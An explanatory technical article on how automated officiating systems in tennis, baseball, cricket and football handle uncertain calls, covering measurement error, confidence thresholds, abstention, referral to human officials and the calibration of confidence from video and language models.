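# Handling indecisive outputs in automated officiating: confidence thresholds, abstention and referral to humans

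## What automated officials do, and when their output settles nothing

Automated officiating is the use of cameras, sensors and software to make, check or advise on the calls of referees, umpires and judges in sport. It grew out of television. The engineer Paul Hawkins developed the Hawk-Eye ball-tracking system to enhance cricket and tennis broadcasts, and it became an officiating tool in 2005 and reached the US Open tennis tournament in 2006 (Lemire, 2025). FIFA, football's world governing body, introduced goal-line technology at the 2014 men's World Cup, video assistant referees (VARs, officials who review incidents on screen) in 2018 and semi-automated offside technology in 2022. Baseball's Automated Ball-Strike system (ABS) tracks each pitch and determines whether it passed through the strike zone, the area over home plate where a pitch counts against a batter who does not swing. The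 Korean league adopted ABS in 2024 and Major League Baseball (MLB) in 2026.

Most calls are easy for these systems. A serve that lands half a metre long is out on any measurement. But some outputs are indecisive, meaning that they do not settle the call because they are marginal, low in confidence, inconsistent or missing. Somebody has to decide in advance what happens in these cases, and the answer depends a good deal on how much authority the rules give the machine.

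### Three arrangements

In some competitions the system rules on every case. In tennis, live line calling uses cameras to follow the ball and a loudspeaker to announce "out" a fraction of a second after the bounce, with no line umpires on court. AFP's *Roland Garros to keep line judges for 2026 tournament* (2025) lists Roland Garros, which is played on clay, as the only one of the four Grand Slam tournaments still without live line calling. In the Korean league, ABS likewise decides every ball and strike, and the home-plate umpire receives the call through an earpiece (The Korea Times, 2024).

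In MLB, a human umpire calls every pitch, and the ABS result confirms or replaces the call only if the batter, pitcher or catcher challenges it immediately. Tennis has the same arrangement, called review line calling, with line umpires on court and a limit on each player's unsuccessful challenges.

Offside technology in football advises a human official, who makes the decision. Roughly, an attacker is offside if he is nearer the opponents' goal than the second-last defender when a team-mate plays the ball. The software proposes the moment of the kick and draws the lines. Under the procedure in the Premier League's *Semi-automated offside technology*, the video assistant referee (VAR) then confirms that the software has picked the right moment, players and body parts.

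Rule-makers choose between these arrangements, and the technology does not determine their choice. MLB tried both full ABS and the challenge version in Triple-A, the highest minor league, during 2023 and 2024, and dropped full ABS because players, managers and fans preferred challenges. The International Tennis Federation (ITF) requires any live system seeking its top classification to show that it can also serve as a review system.

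The arrangement determines who is left to make the call when the machine cannot. A challenge always follows an on-field decision by a human official, so that decision can still stand. If an automated offside adviser fails, the VAR makes the ruling, as they would have anyway. On a tennis court without line umpires, the only official who may have seen the bounce is the chair umpire, whose job was not to watch that line.

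A challenge system also changes the mix of cases. Players in MLB's 2025 spring training trial challenged 2.6% of called pitches, and they had good reason to save their challenges for calls they thought wrong. *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (Blum, 2026) reported that players were right only slightly more than half the time in the first regular season. Many of the challenged pitches were probably close to the edge of the zone. Accuracy averaged over all pitches, most of them easy, is therefore a poor guide to how well a challenge system will do on the pitches it gets.

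### Measurement calls and judgement calls

A measurement call concerns a physical fact, such as whether the ball touched the line, that a sufficiently good instrument could establish. The ITF's *Electronic Line-Calling Systems* (2026) describes using such an instrument to test line-calling systems. Testers typically fire balls at the lines from a cannon, film the bounces with calibrated high-speed cameras, and compare the true point of impact, to the nearest millimetre, with the one the system reported. They can then say whether the system was wrong, and by how much.

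Rule-makers still have to decide which fact counts. The rulebook strike zone is a three-dimensional box, but when MLB tried a three-dimensional version of ABS, curving pitches nicked the edges of the zone and produced inconsistent strikes. A flat zone at the front of the plate gave strikes to slow curveballs that ended in the dirt. The league settled on a flat zone over the middle of the plate. Korean ABS requires the ball to pass through the zone at both the middle and the back of the plate. The same pitch could therefore be a strike in one league and a ball in the other, even if both systems measured it correctly.

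Judgement calls are different because they depend on how an official applies a standard to what everyone can see, such as whether a tackle was careless or a defender played the ball deliberately. Two competent referees can watch the same replay and disagree, and a faster camera will not show which of them is right. Lemire notes that most ice hockey penalties are judgement calls, and quotes Pierluigi Collina, who chairs FIFA's referees committee, as saying that rule interpretations "are not given to artificial intelligence". Richard Paulsen, a University of Michigan researcher who has studied the Korean system, makes a similar distinction in Popular Science, saying that a machine could easily call balls and strikes but more subjective decisions still need people.

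An offside decision can require both a measurement of the attacker's position and a judgement about whether an attacker who never touched the ball interfered with an opponent. FIFA's *Faster offside decisions, more stable referee body cams and more analysis opportunities* (2026) limits the automated part to position. A three-dimensional reconstruction of the match helps the VAR assess interference by showing whether an attacker stood between the goalkeeper and the ball, but it does not decide whether the attacker interfered.

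People also make measurement calls, often badly, and machines have started to make judgement calls. Scientific American's *AI Is Helping Referee Games in Major Sports Leagues, but Limitations Remain* describes work by the games researcher Pooya Soltani, who asked people to mark the moment of a kick on replays like those that officials use. They placed it 132 milliseconds late on average, and an attacker running at eight metres a second covers about a metre in that time. The company Owl AI scored halfpipe snowboarding at the X Games from a single camera, and its software predicted the same first three places as the human judges. Agreement with the judges is the only test of such a prediction, since no instrument measures style. Similarly, the confidence that a model attaches to a foul is at best the chance that a suitable panel of officials would agree.

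### Four kinds of indecisive output

The most familiar case is a measurement close to the line. To reach the ITF's top level, a tennis system must call every test ball correctly within a tolerance of 5 mm either way, and no single bounce may be more than 10 mm from the reference. A system that meets this standard could still report a ball 3 mm out when it touched the line. Running the same images through the same software again will give the same result, and the umpire's eye is less accurate than the cameras, so the sport needs a rule made beforehand. Tennis accepts the measurement as final, while cricket lets the on-field decision stand when the result is marginal, which is known as umpire's call.

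A sharp boundary can hide this sort of doubt. Lee, Han and Ko (2024), in *Analyzing the Impact of the Automatic Ball Strike System in Professional Baseball*, fitted calls from 2,515 Korean games to a curve that gives the chance of a strike:

P(strike) = 1 / (1 + e^(β(d − α)))

Here d is the distance of the pitch from the centre of the zone (adjusted for the zone's shape), α is the distance at which a strike and a ball are equally likely, and β is the steepness of the change from one to the other. The curve was steeper under ABS than under human umpires. Among low pitches that missed the rulebook zone, the share called strikes fell from 10.49% in 2023, under human umpires, to 0.58% in 2024. These results are good evidence that the system was consistent, but not that it located each pitch correctly, because a tracker that placed every ball a centimetre too high would produce an equally sharp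 boundary in the wrong place.

Other systems classify events instead of measuring distance from a line. FIFA has developed software that identifies which player last touched a ball before it went out, and Lemire puts its success rate at 82.5%. A classifier of this type typically gives a probability to each answer. It might give the blue team 99% on one incident and 55% on the next, and the overall success rate does not distinguish the two. More evidence may well resolve the low-confidence case, whether it comes from another camera angle or from a person who understands what the players were doing. For the 2026 World Cup, FIFA also used a chip in the ball to help officials decide who touched it last, which brings the decision closer to a measurement. But seeking more evidence when confidence is low only targets the right incidents if the probabilities are accurate, so that answers given 55%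 are correct about 55% of the time.

Some systems give different answers to the same case. The ITF asks vendors to state whether their system makes the same decision when the input is constant. Software that computes a trajectory from fixed images normally does. A language model, or a video model that answers in words, usually chooses those words partly at random, so it may call a tackle a foul on one run and fair on the next. A small change in the wording of the question can also change the answer. A single run can't reveal this inconsistency, so the designer has to put the case to the model several times and count the answers, which may take too long during a live match. Agreement across the runs doesn't prove the answer right, since a model can repeat the same mistake.

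Finally, the system may produce no output at all. MLB's *Everything you need to know about the new ABS Challenge System* (2026) reports that technical glitches left four pitches out of 88,534 untracked in the 2025 trial, or about one in 22,000. A late output can have the same effect as a missing one. During earlier minor-league trials, umpires had permission to abandon ABS and call the game themselves if its delays interfered with play. The first task is to notice that an output is missing. It should then count for neither side, because it gives no information about where the ball went.

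A missing output is hard to notice in live line calling because silence is also the normal signal for a ball that landed in. Open Court (2024) describes a match in Montreal in which a return by Alejandro Tabilo appeared well long and the system made no call. This was a silent failure, meaning that the missing output looked like a normal ruling, and Wimbledon had another in 2025. Automated systems need some equivalent of the "unsighted" signal that human line umpires give. In its duties and procedures for officials, the ITF (2025) tells line umpires to give this signal promptly when they cannot make a call, so that nobody takes silence for a ruling.

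### The three-way decision

An official who gives the unsighted signal is abstaining, which means declining to rule. An automated system that can also abstain has three possible outputs instead of two. For a line call, these are "in", "out" and "abstain".

An automated official usually decides whether to rule or abstain based on its confidence, the probability it assigns to its own call being right. The designer sets a threshold, say 90%. The system rules "out" if it gives "out" a probability of at least 90%, rules "in" if it gives "in" at least 90%, and otherwise abstains. When the system takes a measurement, the threshold can be a distance. The system then rules only if the ball is more than a set number of millimetres from the edge of the line, on either side, and abstains if the ball is within this uncertain band.

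When a system abstains, its coverage, the share of all cases on which it rules, falls. For example, the ITF's middle classification requires 80% correct calls on balls within 25 mm of the edge of the line and 95% on balls from 25 to 100 mm away. A system that just meets this standard and rules on 50 balls of each sort will get about 12 or 13 of the 100 calls wrong. If it abstains on the close ones (supposing it can tell which they are), it will get two or three wrong, but its coverage will drop to 50% and somebody else will have to make the other 50 calls. In a real match far fewer balls land so near a line, so coverage would fall much less, though the calls the system gave up would be the ones the players care about.

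At the 2026 World Cup, the offside system sends an audio signal to the assistant referee when a player is more than 10 cm offside. TNT Sports' *Updated semi-automated offside technology will be introduced at World Cup* (2026) explains that officials still decide the closest cases. The threshold was 50 cm in earlier versions, so the alerts now cover more offside positions. Complete Sports (2026), relaying BBC Sport, says the 50 cm threshold was used in trials at the Club World Cup and the Intercontinental Cup. TNT Sports says it was used at the 2022 World Cup, which is hard to reconcile with FIFA's own account of alerts going to the video room that year. An assistant who hears nothing cannot tell whether the attacker was two metres onside or 6 cm offside, because the system is silent in both cases.

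After an abstention, the case still needs a result. The system or the rules may refer it to a human official. For instance, when several players block the cameras' view of an offside, a Premier League VAR can go back to drawing the lines by hand. If neither the system nor a reviewer can settle the call, a default ruling applies. Under the ITF's procedures, the original call stands whenever electronic review cannot reach a decision, and MLB does the same with an untracked pitch. Both rules depend on there being an original call. If a live line-calling system breaks down, there may be none, and the ITF's instruction is to stop the match.

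A designer can take these problems in order, since most depend on the answer to the one before. The first step is to estimate the possible error, either by working out how far a measurement may be off or by getting a usable confidence from a model that judges video or text. The designer then checks that confidence against cases with known answers, because a 90% threshold means little if calls made at 90% turn out right 70% of the time. With that result, the designer can set a threshold or decide to let the machine rule on everything. The designer must then choose the default ruling, decide how a case reaches a human official and what that official sees, and provide for outputs that never arrive. The last step is to test whether the whole procedure treats contestants alike. Paulsen and his colleague Jimin Song report that leading Korean hitters walked less and struck out more once ABS took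 over, which suggests to them that umpires had favoured famous batters on borderline pitches. Returning those pitches to umpires could bring that favouritism back.

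## Estimating the uncertainty of a measured call

Suppose a tracking system puts a tennis ball 4 mm inside the line. The ball was almost certainly in if the system's errors are usually about 1 mm, but it may well have been out if they are usually about 10 mm. To judge how far to trust the call, a designer therefore needs the distance from the line, the typical size of the error, and a way to combine the two.

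### From an error to a probability

Let x be the true distance of the ball inside the edge of the line and m the distance that the system measures, so that m = x + e, where e is the error. Assume that the errors follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve) centred on zero with standard deviation s. About 68% of errors are then smaller than s, and about 95% are smaller than 2s. Assume also that balls land evenly near the line, so that before the measurement a ball 3 mm in was no more likely than a ball 3 mm out. Given the measurement, the possible true positions form the same bell curve, now centred on m. The call is right if the true position is on the same side of the edge as m, and the chance of that is

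P(right) = Φ(d/s)

Here d is the measured distance from the edge, on either side, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. The call is right 50% of the time when the ball is measured exactly on the edge, 69% at half a standard deviation from it, 84% at one, 98% at two and 99.9% at three.

Assuming an even spread is usually safe, because the number of balls barely changes over a few millimetres, even though tennis players aim inside the lines and pitchers aim near the edges of the zone. Assuming that the errors centre on zero is riskier, because the system may have a systematic error. If it places every ball a distance b too far in, the chance that an "in" call is right becomes Φ((d − b)/s). An "in" call on a ball measured exactly b inside the line then has a 50% chance of being right, however small s is.

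### The baseball figures

MLB's published error figures for ABS come from Jayson Stark's report in The Athletic, *MLB's robot umps are not perfect. How much should we care?* (2026). League officials said the system locates a pitch to within 0.39 inch with 95% confidence and to within 0.48 inch with 99% confidence. They put the median error in 2026 spring training at about 0.16 inch. The sports site Defector gives MLB's "margin of error" as about one-sixth of an inch, which appears to be the same median. Calling the median a margin of error understates the uncertainty, because half of all pitches have a larger error.

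None of these figures is the s in the formula. A call at the side of the plate depends only on the horizontal error, and a call at the top of the zone only on the vertical error, whereas "within 0.39 inch" most naturally means a distance in any direction. If the horizontal and vertical errors are independent and both have standard deviation s, the chance that the total error is less than r is

P(error < r) = 1 − e^(−r²/2s²)

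This reaches 95% at r = 2.45s and 99% at r = 3.03s. Dividing 0.39 by 2.45 or 0.48 by 3.03 gives 0.16 inch, so the two figures imply the same error per axis.

The median doesn't fit as well. With s at 0.16 inch, the median error should be 0.19 inch, but MLB reported 0.16, which matches s only by coincidence. Working back from the median alone gives an s of about 0.14 inch. The spring training pitches may have come from a different set of tests, or the errors may not follow a bell curve. The league may also have meant distances along a single axis. In that case, the 95% figure implies an s of 0.20 inch and the median should be about 0.13 inch, which is too low by about as much as the first estimate was too high. The table gives the chance, for all three values of s, that a pitch ABS places inside the zone was really outside it.

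| Measured distance inside the zone | s = 0.14 inch | s = 0.16 inch | s = 0.20 inch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 inch | 24% | 27% | 31% |
| 0.2 inch | 8% | 11% | 16% |
| 0.3 inch | 2% | 3% | 7% |
| 0.4 inch | 0.2% | 0.6% | 2% |

These percentages are reconstructed from three published numbers, and MLB has not endorsed them. The estimate for the closest pitches is fairly reliable, because with any of the three values, a pitch measured as a strike by 0.1 inch would be called wrongly roughly a quarter of the time or a little more. The estimate at 0.3 inch is much less reliable, and anyone setting a threshold at that distance would need better data.

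ESPN's review of the opening weekend of the 2026 season, carried in ABC7's *MLB 2026* (2026), counted a dozen challenges to pitches within the stated margin of error. If those pitches were spread evenly across the margin, about four of the twelve rulings were probably wrong, but nobody can tell which ones. ABS still rules on such pitches because MLB has not set a range within which a call is treated as uncertain.

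Defector argues that a human would not have done better, and the physics supports this. The Hardball Times' *The Physics of RoboUmp* calculated that a tracker with small systematic errors should match umpires on inside and outside pitches as long as its random errors stay below about 0.9 inch. That benchmark is rough because it rests on an umpire error rate of 5%, which the article gives as hearsay. On a pitch 0.1 inch from the edge, an umpire whose random errors had a standard deviation of 0.9 inch would be right about 54% of the time, and ABS would be right about 73% of the time. The umpire's original call therefore adds very little to the cameras' measurement, and a second look by the same umpire would add little more.

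### Errors that repeat

Mismeasuring a batter's height can cause a systematic error in ABS, even if the ball is tracked accurately. Defector explains that the top of the zone is set at 53.5% of the batter's height and the bottom at 27%. A half-inch mistake in the height would therefore move the top edge by about 0.27 inch, more than one and a half standard deviations of the tracking error, and would move it in the same direction for every pitch that batter faced. MLB had its hitters measured independently before the season, which should keep such mistakes small, but a figure for the cameras' tracking accuracy does not include them.

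Calibration is another source of uncertainty. Photographs published by CICES, an institution for surveyors, show a crew calibrating Hawk-Eye at a cricket ground with a total station (a surveying instrument that measures angles and distances) and a row of temporary targets beside the pitch. A mistake in the survey would affect the measured position of every ball the system tracked there.

A league-wide error figure can hide bias at individual venues. Suppose the system reads 0.1 inch high in one ballpark and 0.1 inch low in another. The pooled errors centre on zero, and the difference between the parks increases s. Within each park, the errors are less scattered than the league figure suggests, but they are not centred on zero. This bias is visible only when errors are broken down by venue. The ITF requires at least two venues when it evaluates a system for its top level, to check that performance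 does not depend on where the vendor installed it.

### Hawk-Eye's mean error and its critics

The longest-running argument about published error figures concerns tennis. In the 2007 Wimbledon men's final against Roger Federer, Rafael Nadal challenged an "out" call on one of his shots. Hawk-Eye showed the ball 1 mm in, and the call was reversed. At the time, Hawk-Eye's website listed a mean error of 3.6 mm for the system.

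In *You cannot be serious!* (2008), Collins and Evans, two social scientists at Cardiff University, objected that a mean error reveals little about the worst cases. A mean error of 3.6 mm could come from a system that is always off by about that much, or from one that is usually off by 2 mm and occasionally by 30 mm. The worst cases depend on the distribution of errors, which they could not find in public. To show what the mean might imply, they assumed a normal distribution without systematic error. The standard deviation is then about 1.25 times the mean error, or 4.5 mm. One call in 20 would be off by more than 9 mm, and one in 100 by more than 11.7 mm. With an s of 4.5 mm, the formula gives the Wimbledon call a 59% chance of being right.

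Collins and Evans wanted to keep the system. In Sports Video Group's *Professors Say Public Needs to Know Sports Dispute Technology Not Perfect* (2008), Collins's view was roughly that it was "a great idea", provided that fans knew it made errors. Collins and Evans proposed showing the error on screen with each replay, as a bar or circle around the ball or as a percentage, so that a commentator could tell viewers that a call was, say, 90% certain. The replay would also carry a "health warning" that it was a simulation, because they had met professors with strong technical backgrounds who thought the replays were recordings. Hawk-Eye's *ELC How it Works* (2016) explains that the software actually triangulates the ball's position in each frame, joins the positions into a trajectory, and uses that to calculate where the ball touched the court.

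Hawk-Eye replied that its errors do not follow a normal distribution, but it did not publish the actual distribution. The Cardiff researchers answered that without it they had nothing better to use than the normal one. According to Popular Science's *How Accurate Is Hawk-Eye, Tennis's Ball-Caller?*, Hawkins also said that the system had made the right call every time in tests. Stuart Miller of the ITF told Nature News that he was "not sure that the role of Hawk-Eye is public education". Cardiff University's *Hawk Eye Debate* lists a later open letter to Hawkins and his reply. Another Cardiff paper, *Video Assistant Referee VAR judgement versus measurement* (2020), still said that tennis relies on a mechanism whose errors on close calls are unknown.

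Hawk-Eye had a point about the large errors. Under the ITF rules that Collins and Evans quote, no test bounce could be more than 10 mm out. If errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4.5 mm, about 2.6% would exceed that limit, and a system would have only a 7% chance of staying within it for 100 bounces. Hawk-Eye had passed the ITF's evaluation, but the shape of its error distribution need not be the reason. It gives its mean error in the 2006 ITF tests as 2.6 mm, and a system with normally distributed errors of that smaller average size would stay within the limit for 100 bounces about 80% of the time.

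The dispute over the error distribution hardly matters for the closest calls. Suppose Hawk-Eye's errors were spread evenly up to 7.2 mm in either direction. The mean error would still be 3.6 mm. A ball measured 1 mm in would be out 43% of the time, compared with 41% under the bell curve, so the Wimbledon call would be close to a guess even if Hawk-Eye is right about the distribution. The difference is larger at 8 mm, where the even spread gives no chance of a wrong call and the bell curve gives about 4%.

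The mean error can still be used to estimate how many calls are wrong. If balls land evenly near the line, the expected number of wrong calls is the number of balls per millimetre multiplied by the mean error in millimetres, whatever the shape of the error distribution. George Mather, who analysed 1,380 challenges, told Collins and Evans that Hawk-Eye put roughly 25% of the bounces within 10 mm of the line, or about 17 per millimetre across that 20 mm band. A mean error of 3.6 mm would imply about 60 wrong rulings among the 1,380, and a mean of 2.6 mm about 45, or between 3% and 5% of challenges. These estimates assume that the system was as accurate in matches as in tests and that the published mean refers to distance from the line.

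Hawkins's perfect test record is weaker evidence than it seems. The ITF told Collins and Evans that a full evaluation normally used 100 to 120 bounces, about 10% of them within 5 mm of the line. A system that called ten out of ten such balls correctly could still have a true error rate as high as 26% on them. The ITF also accepted wrong calls within 5 mm of the edge, so the perfect record may include wrong calls within that tolerance.

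The human witnesses were not reliable either. In its analysis of the Wimbledon point, Hawk-Eye conceded that it could not prove the ball was in, but argued that a fast ball can graze the line and skid, so that it appears to land beyond it. The ITF's account of the physics supports this. A ball flattens as it lands, then slides or rolls, and leaves the ground in a different place from where it first touched. On a hard court, the pressure may become high enough to leave a mark only after first contact. The mark is then smaller than the area the ball touched, so a ball that clipped the line could leave a mark wholly outside it.

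Collins and Evans raised a further difficulty that better cameras would not remove. Paint on grass has no edge that anyone can define to a millimetre, and neither does a furry tennis ball. A sport can settle the matter by making the computer's line the official one, as tennis in effect does, but "in by 1 mm" then describes the computer's model of the court rather than the painted line.

### What tennis now requires

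Until 2025, the ITF had a single pass mark for line-calling systems. ITF's *New classification tiers for electronic line calling systems* (2025) announced three levels: Gold for Grand Slams and the main professional tours, Silver for the tier below, and Bronze. Gold systems must meet limits on wrong calls and on the error for any single bounce, and their average error on each line may not exceed 5 mm.

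The requirements give rough values of s if we assume that errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, balls are spread evenly over the test range, and the system only just meets the standard. For Gold, s is the value that gives an even chance of all 50 bounces falling within the 10 mm limit.

| Level | Correct calls required within 25 mm of the edge | Implied s | Chance that a call 10 mm from the edge is right |
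|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 100%, with a 5 mm tolerance | 4 mm | 99% |
| Silver | 80% | 13 mm | 78% |
| Bronze, lines along the court | 75% | 17 mm | 72% |
| Bronze, baselines and service lines | 65% | 32 mm | 62% |

Bronze systems may make more mistakes on baselines and service lines, which run across the court. This fits Collins and Evans's suggestion that errors are probably largest in the direction the ball is travelling. Most shots travel up and down the court, so this error affects whether a ball is called long more than whether it is called wide. This is a reason to use a different s for each type of line.

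A single s also doesn't account for gross errors. The standard permits Silver systems to get 5% of calls wrong on balls 25 to 100 mm from the edge, where a bell curve with an s of 13 mm would produce only about 0.2% wrong calls. The higher limit allows for occasional failures, such as tracking the wrong object, that have little to do with ordinary measurement error. The formula would give a call affected by such a failure a nearly 100% probability of being correct.

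The ITF's *Classified Electronic Line Calling Systems* lists systems from Hawk-Eye, Foxtenn, IMG Arena and Bolt6 as Gold on hard, grass and clay courts, and PlayReplay and Zenniz as Silver on hard courts only.

Each accuracy test covers at least five places on the court, with at least ten bounces at each within 100 mm of the edge. The ITF or a tournament can also ask for a shorter check on site, normally before play starts. The operator takes ten shots at each of three places, and for a Gold system the official calculates a score:

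Score = 10 × (A + T + W) / √n

A is the average error in millimetres, T is the number of shots with an error above 10 mm, W is the number of wrong calls outside the 5 mm tolerance, and n is the number of shots. The system passes if the score is below 10. Otherwise, testing moves to a fourth location and the official recalculates the score.

To pass with 30 shots, the sum of A, T and W must stay below about 5.5. A system with an average error of 3 mm and one shot more than 10 mm out would score 7.3. If that shot also produced a wrong call, the system would score 9.1 and still pass. The check is a sensible way to catch a camera that has moved, because a shift in calibration quickly raises the average error, but it is poor at detecting rare errors. If 1% of a system's errors exceeded 10 mm, a sample of 30 shots would include none of them 74% of the time. The shots also normally arrive at 80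 to 120 km/h, well below the speed of a professional serve.

The ITF asks vendors on its application form whether their software can display the system's accuracy, and how it calculates that accuracy. This feature is close to what Collins and Evans wanted, but the ITF does not require it.

### Prediction beyond the last image

Cameras in tennis and baseball can usually follow the ball up to the place where its position decides the call. Pitcher List's *ABS Technology and the Precarious Balance Between Human and Machine* reports that five cameras in each ballpark track pitches at 300 frames a second. A 90 mph pitch travels about five inches between frames, so the cameras often have no image of the ball at the exact middle of the plate. But they have images on either side, and the path between them is smooth. If two positions have independent errors of s, the point halfway between them has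 an error of 0.7s.

Cricket asks for something harder. A batter is out leg before wicket if the pads stop a ball that would have gone on to hit the stumps, the three upright posts behind the batter. The ball never gets there, so the system has to extend its path beyond the last image. In the simplest case, the software draws a straight line through two positions a distance L apart and extends it by a further distance D. The error of the prediction is then

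s × √((1 + D/L)² + (D/L)²)

If a system uses two images to track the ball over one metre after the bounce and must project its path two metres further, the error in the projected position is 3.6 times the error in a single measured position. With only half a metre of tracked flight, it is 6.4 times. Real systems use more than two images, which reduces the error, but the path of a ball that swings in the air must be fitted with a curve, and extending a curve is less certain than extending a straight line.

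Hawkins's own figures, quoted by Collins and Evans, show the same pattern. In tests with a bowling machine, the company filmed thousands of balls all the way to the stumps, discarded the images from the last two metres or so, and compared the predicted point of impact with the real one. The prediction was accurate to about 5 mm. For balls that strike the pad very soon after bouncing, Hawkins put the accuracy at within 20 mm. It is not clear whether these figures are averages or limits. If they were standard deviations, a ball predicted to hit 10 mm inside the edge of the stumps would really have hit 98% of the time with the 5 mm figure and 69% with the 20 mm figure. A single error figure for the whole system would hide that difference, which is why cricket sets distance limits on predictions.

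Hiding the end of a recorded flight is a good test because the prediction can be checked against the ball's true path, which is normally unobservable. Collins and Evans suggested varying both the cut-off and the place where the ball bounced, so that each prediction could have an error estimate suited to its geometry. However, a bowling machine will not reproduce every kind of delivery, and the tests may understate the error for a worn ball that curves late.

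Ball tracking in tennis involves some prediction too. Collins and Evans describe a 2003 engineering paper on an early version of Hawk-Eye that had trouble with half-volleys, which are shots hit immediately after the bounce. The ball's upward path was often too short to measure, so the software estimated it from the incoming flight and an assumed loss of speed.

### Getting the moment wrong

Even if an offside system locates both players perfectly, it will compare the wrong positions if it has the wrong moment for the pass.

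At 50 frames a second, there are 20 milliseconds between frames. Suppose an attacker runs towards goal as a defender steps up the pitch, and the gap between them changes at 8 metres a second, or 16 cm per frame. If officials choose the frame nearest the kick, the timing error can be up to 8 cm either way, with a standard deviation of about 4.6 cm. If they always choose the first frame in which the foot has visibly touched the ball, they will be 10 milliseconds late on average, which puts this attacker an average of 8 cm too far forward. Drawing the lines more carefully would not correct this error.

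The 2026 World Cup ball contained a motion sensor that took readings 500 times a second, according to Ingenia's *Football by numbers* (2026). This narrows the moment of the kick to a 2-millisecond interval, in which the gap changes by only 1.6 cm. The standard deviation from timing drops to about half a centimetre, provided the sensor's clock agrees with the cameras'. A constant delay between the two would be another systematic error.

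Once timing is this good, most of the remaining error comes from locating the players' bodies. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

s = √(s_attacker² + s_defender² + (v × s_time)²)

Here v is the speed at which the gap changes and s_time is the standard deviation of the timing error. Ingenia gives no accuracy figure for body tracking, so this example assumes an error of 2 cm for each player. With 50-frame-per-second video, the combined s is 5.4 cm, and an attacker measured 5 cm offside is actually offside 82% of the time. With the ball sensor, s falls to 2.9 cm and the probability rises to 96%. A faster sensor would barely reduce s further, because the two body-tracking errors alone combine to 2.8 cm.

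FIFA also had every player at the tournament scanned to build a personal 3D model. Earlier versions of the system tracked 29 points on each body. A scan should reduce errors in the size and shape of a shoulder or boot, but the system still has to locate it from camera images, sometimes when other players block the view. Smithsonian Magazine's *When Algorithms Take the Field* (2025) reports that Hawk-Eye apologised in 2020 and 2022 for wrong goal-line calls after players had blocked its cameras.

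To validate an offside system, testers would need an independent record of the kick and the players' positions, in crowded penalty areas as well as for runners in open space. They should report the error in the gap between the attacker and the defender, because that gap decides the call. If the system places both players 5 cm too far forward, the errors cancel out, but if it misplaces only the attacker, an onside goal can be disallowed.

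## Getting a confidence from models that judge video or text

For a line call, a designer can work out the chance of error from the distance to the line and the typical size of the tracking error. A tackle has no comparable measurement, so when a model classifies one as a foul from a replay, the designer can estimate its uncertainty only from the model's output or by comparing several of its answers.

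A designer can read the probability the model assigns to each possible answer, ask the model to state its confidence, or offer it a "not sure" option. The designer can also give the model the same case several times or, if it is comparing two contestants, swap their order, to see whether its answer changes. These methods are all indirect, and they may give different results for the same incident.

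### Class probabilities

A classifier is a model that chooses from a fixed list of answers. *SoccerNet 2025 Challenges Results* (2025) sets out a typical version for football. From two to four synchronised camera views, the software must choose a severity (no offence, offence without a card, yellow card or red card) and one of eight types of action, such as a tackle, a hold or a dive. The classifier computes a score z for each answer and usually converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax formula:

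P(k) = e^(z_k) / Σ e^(z_j)

Softmax divides the exponential of each answer's score by the sum of the exponentials for all the answers. With two answers, scores of 2 for "offence" and 1 for "no offence" become probabilities of 73% and 27%. The probabilities always add up to 100%, even if a defender's back hides the contact in the clip.

Suppose the model gives 40% to no offence, 35% to an offence without a card, 20% to a yellow card and 5% to a red. The most likely answer is "no offence", but the three kinds of offence total 60%. The designer therefore has to decide which question the confidence is about before setting a threshold.

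Class probabilities need only one run, so they add almost no computation. Their meaning depends on the labels that the model learned from. *Missed Fouls under Selective Review* (2026) fitted models to the calls that officials made in NBA basketball. For the reviewed plays that the better model rated most likely to draw a call, its average predicted probability was 14.2%, and officials made a call on 13.9% of them. The two figures agree closely, but the model predicts whether an official will make a call, so it will also give a low probability to any kind of contact that officials routinely miss.

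Models that answer in words assign a probability to each possible next word, including the letters of a multiple-choice answer. *Not Another Text Benchmark* (2026) compared these probabilities in two models that did badly at matching video frames. Qwen2.5-72B spread its probability over several options, more so for video than for text, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was overconfident with both. The probabilities are also often unavailable. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 language models as judges but left out confidence because most providers did not expose these probabilities.

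### Stated confidence

Asking a model to state its confidence as a number works with any model and takes one run. The model can also answer with a phrase such as "probably a foul", but then someone has to measure how often its "probably" answers are right.

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 four-option questions and had them state a probability with each answer. The score was the average squared gap between that probability and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better, and guessing at random with a stated 25% scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer, but five of the models did worse than random guessing. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, gave nearly all its answers either about 25% or between 80% and 100%. With a model like that, moving a threshold from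 50% to 75% would change almost nothing.

None of those questions involved refereeing, and a model's stated confidence can be much less useful on another task. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six frontier models could judge an author's age from a piece of writing. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher when the model was wrong. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models (3 to 9 billion parameters) give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or not. Their word probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones better than their stated confidence does.

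A model's confidence scores can be far too high and still rank cases usefully. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open mathematical problems that it rated at least 50% likely to solve. It was highly overconfident, but it tended to give higher probabilities to the problems it solved. An official with time to review only a few incidents could use such a ranking to choose them, and a designer could correct the scores using cases with known answers.

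### A "not sure" option

*RefereeBench* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, April 2026) offered this option in a test of video models as referees. About 30 certified referees labelled 925 broadcast clips from 11 sports, which yielded 6,475 multiple-choice questions about whether there was a foul, what kind it was, what penalty it deserved and why, who was involved and when it happened. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8 had the best overall accuracy at 61.1%, followed by Gemini-3-Flash at 60.6%. GPT-5 reached 54.8%. These models date from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what the models of late 2026 can do.

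When asked whether a foul occurred, the models could answer yes, no or "I am not Sure". Xu and colleagues do not report how often the models gave the "I am not Sure" answer, or whether it counted as an error. This omission matters because a model that is unsure about 30% of incidents is much more useful to an official than one that is wrong about 30%.

High scores on that question are also weaker evidence of ability than they seem, because the main clips were chosen for containing an incident and a model that always answered "yes" would do very well. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 81.0% on whether there was a foul but only 32.1% on which foul it was, where guessing would give 25%.

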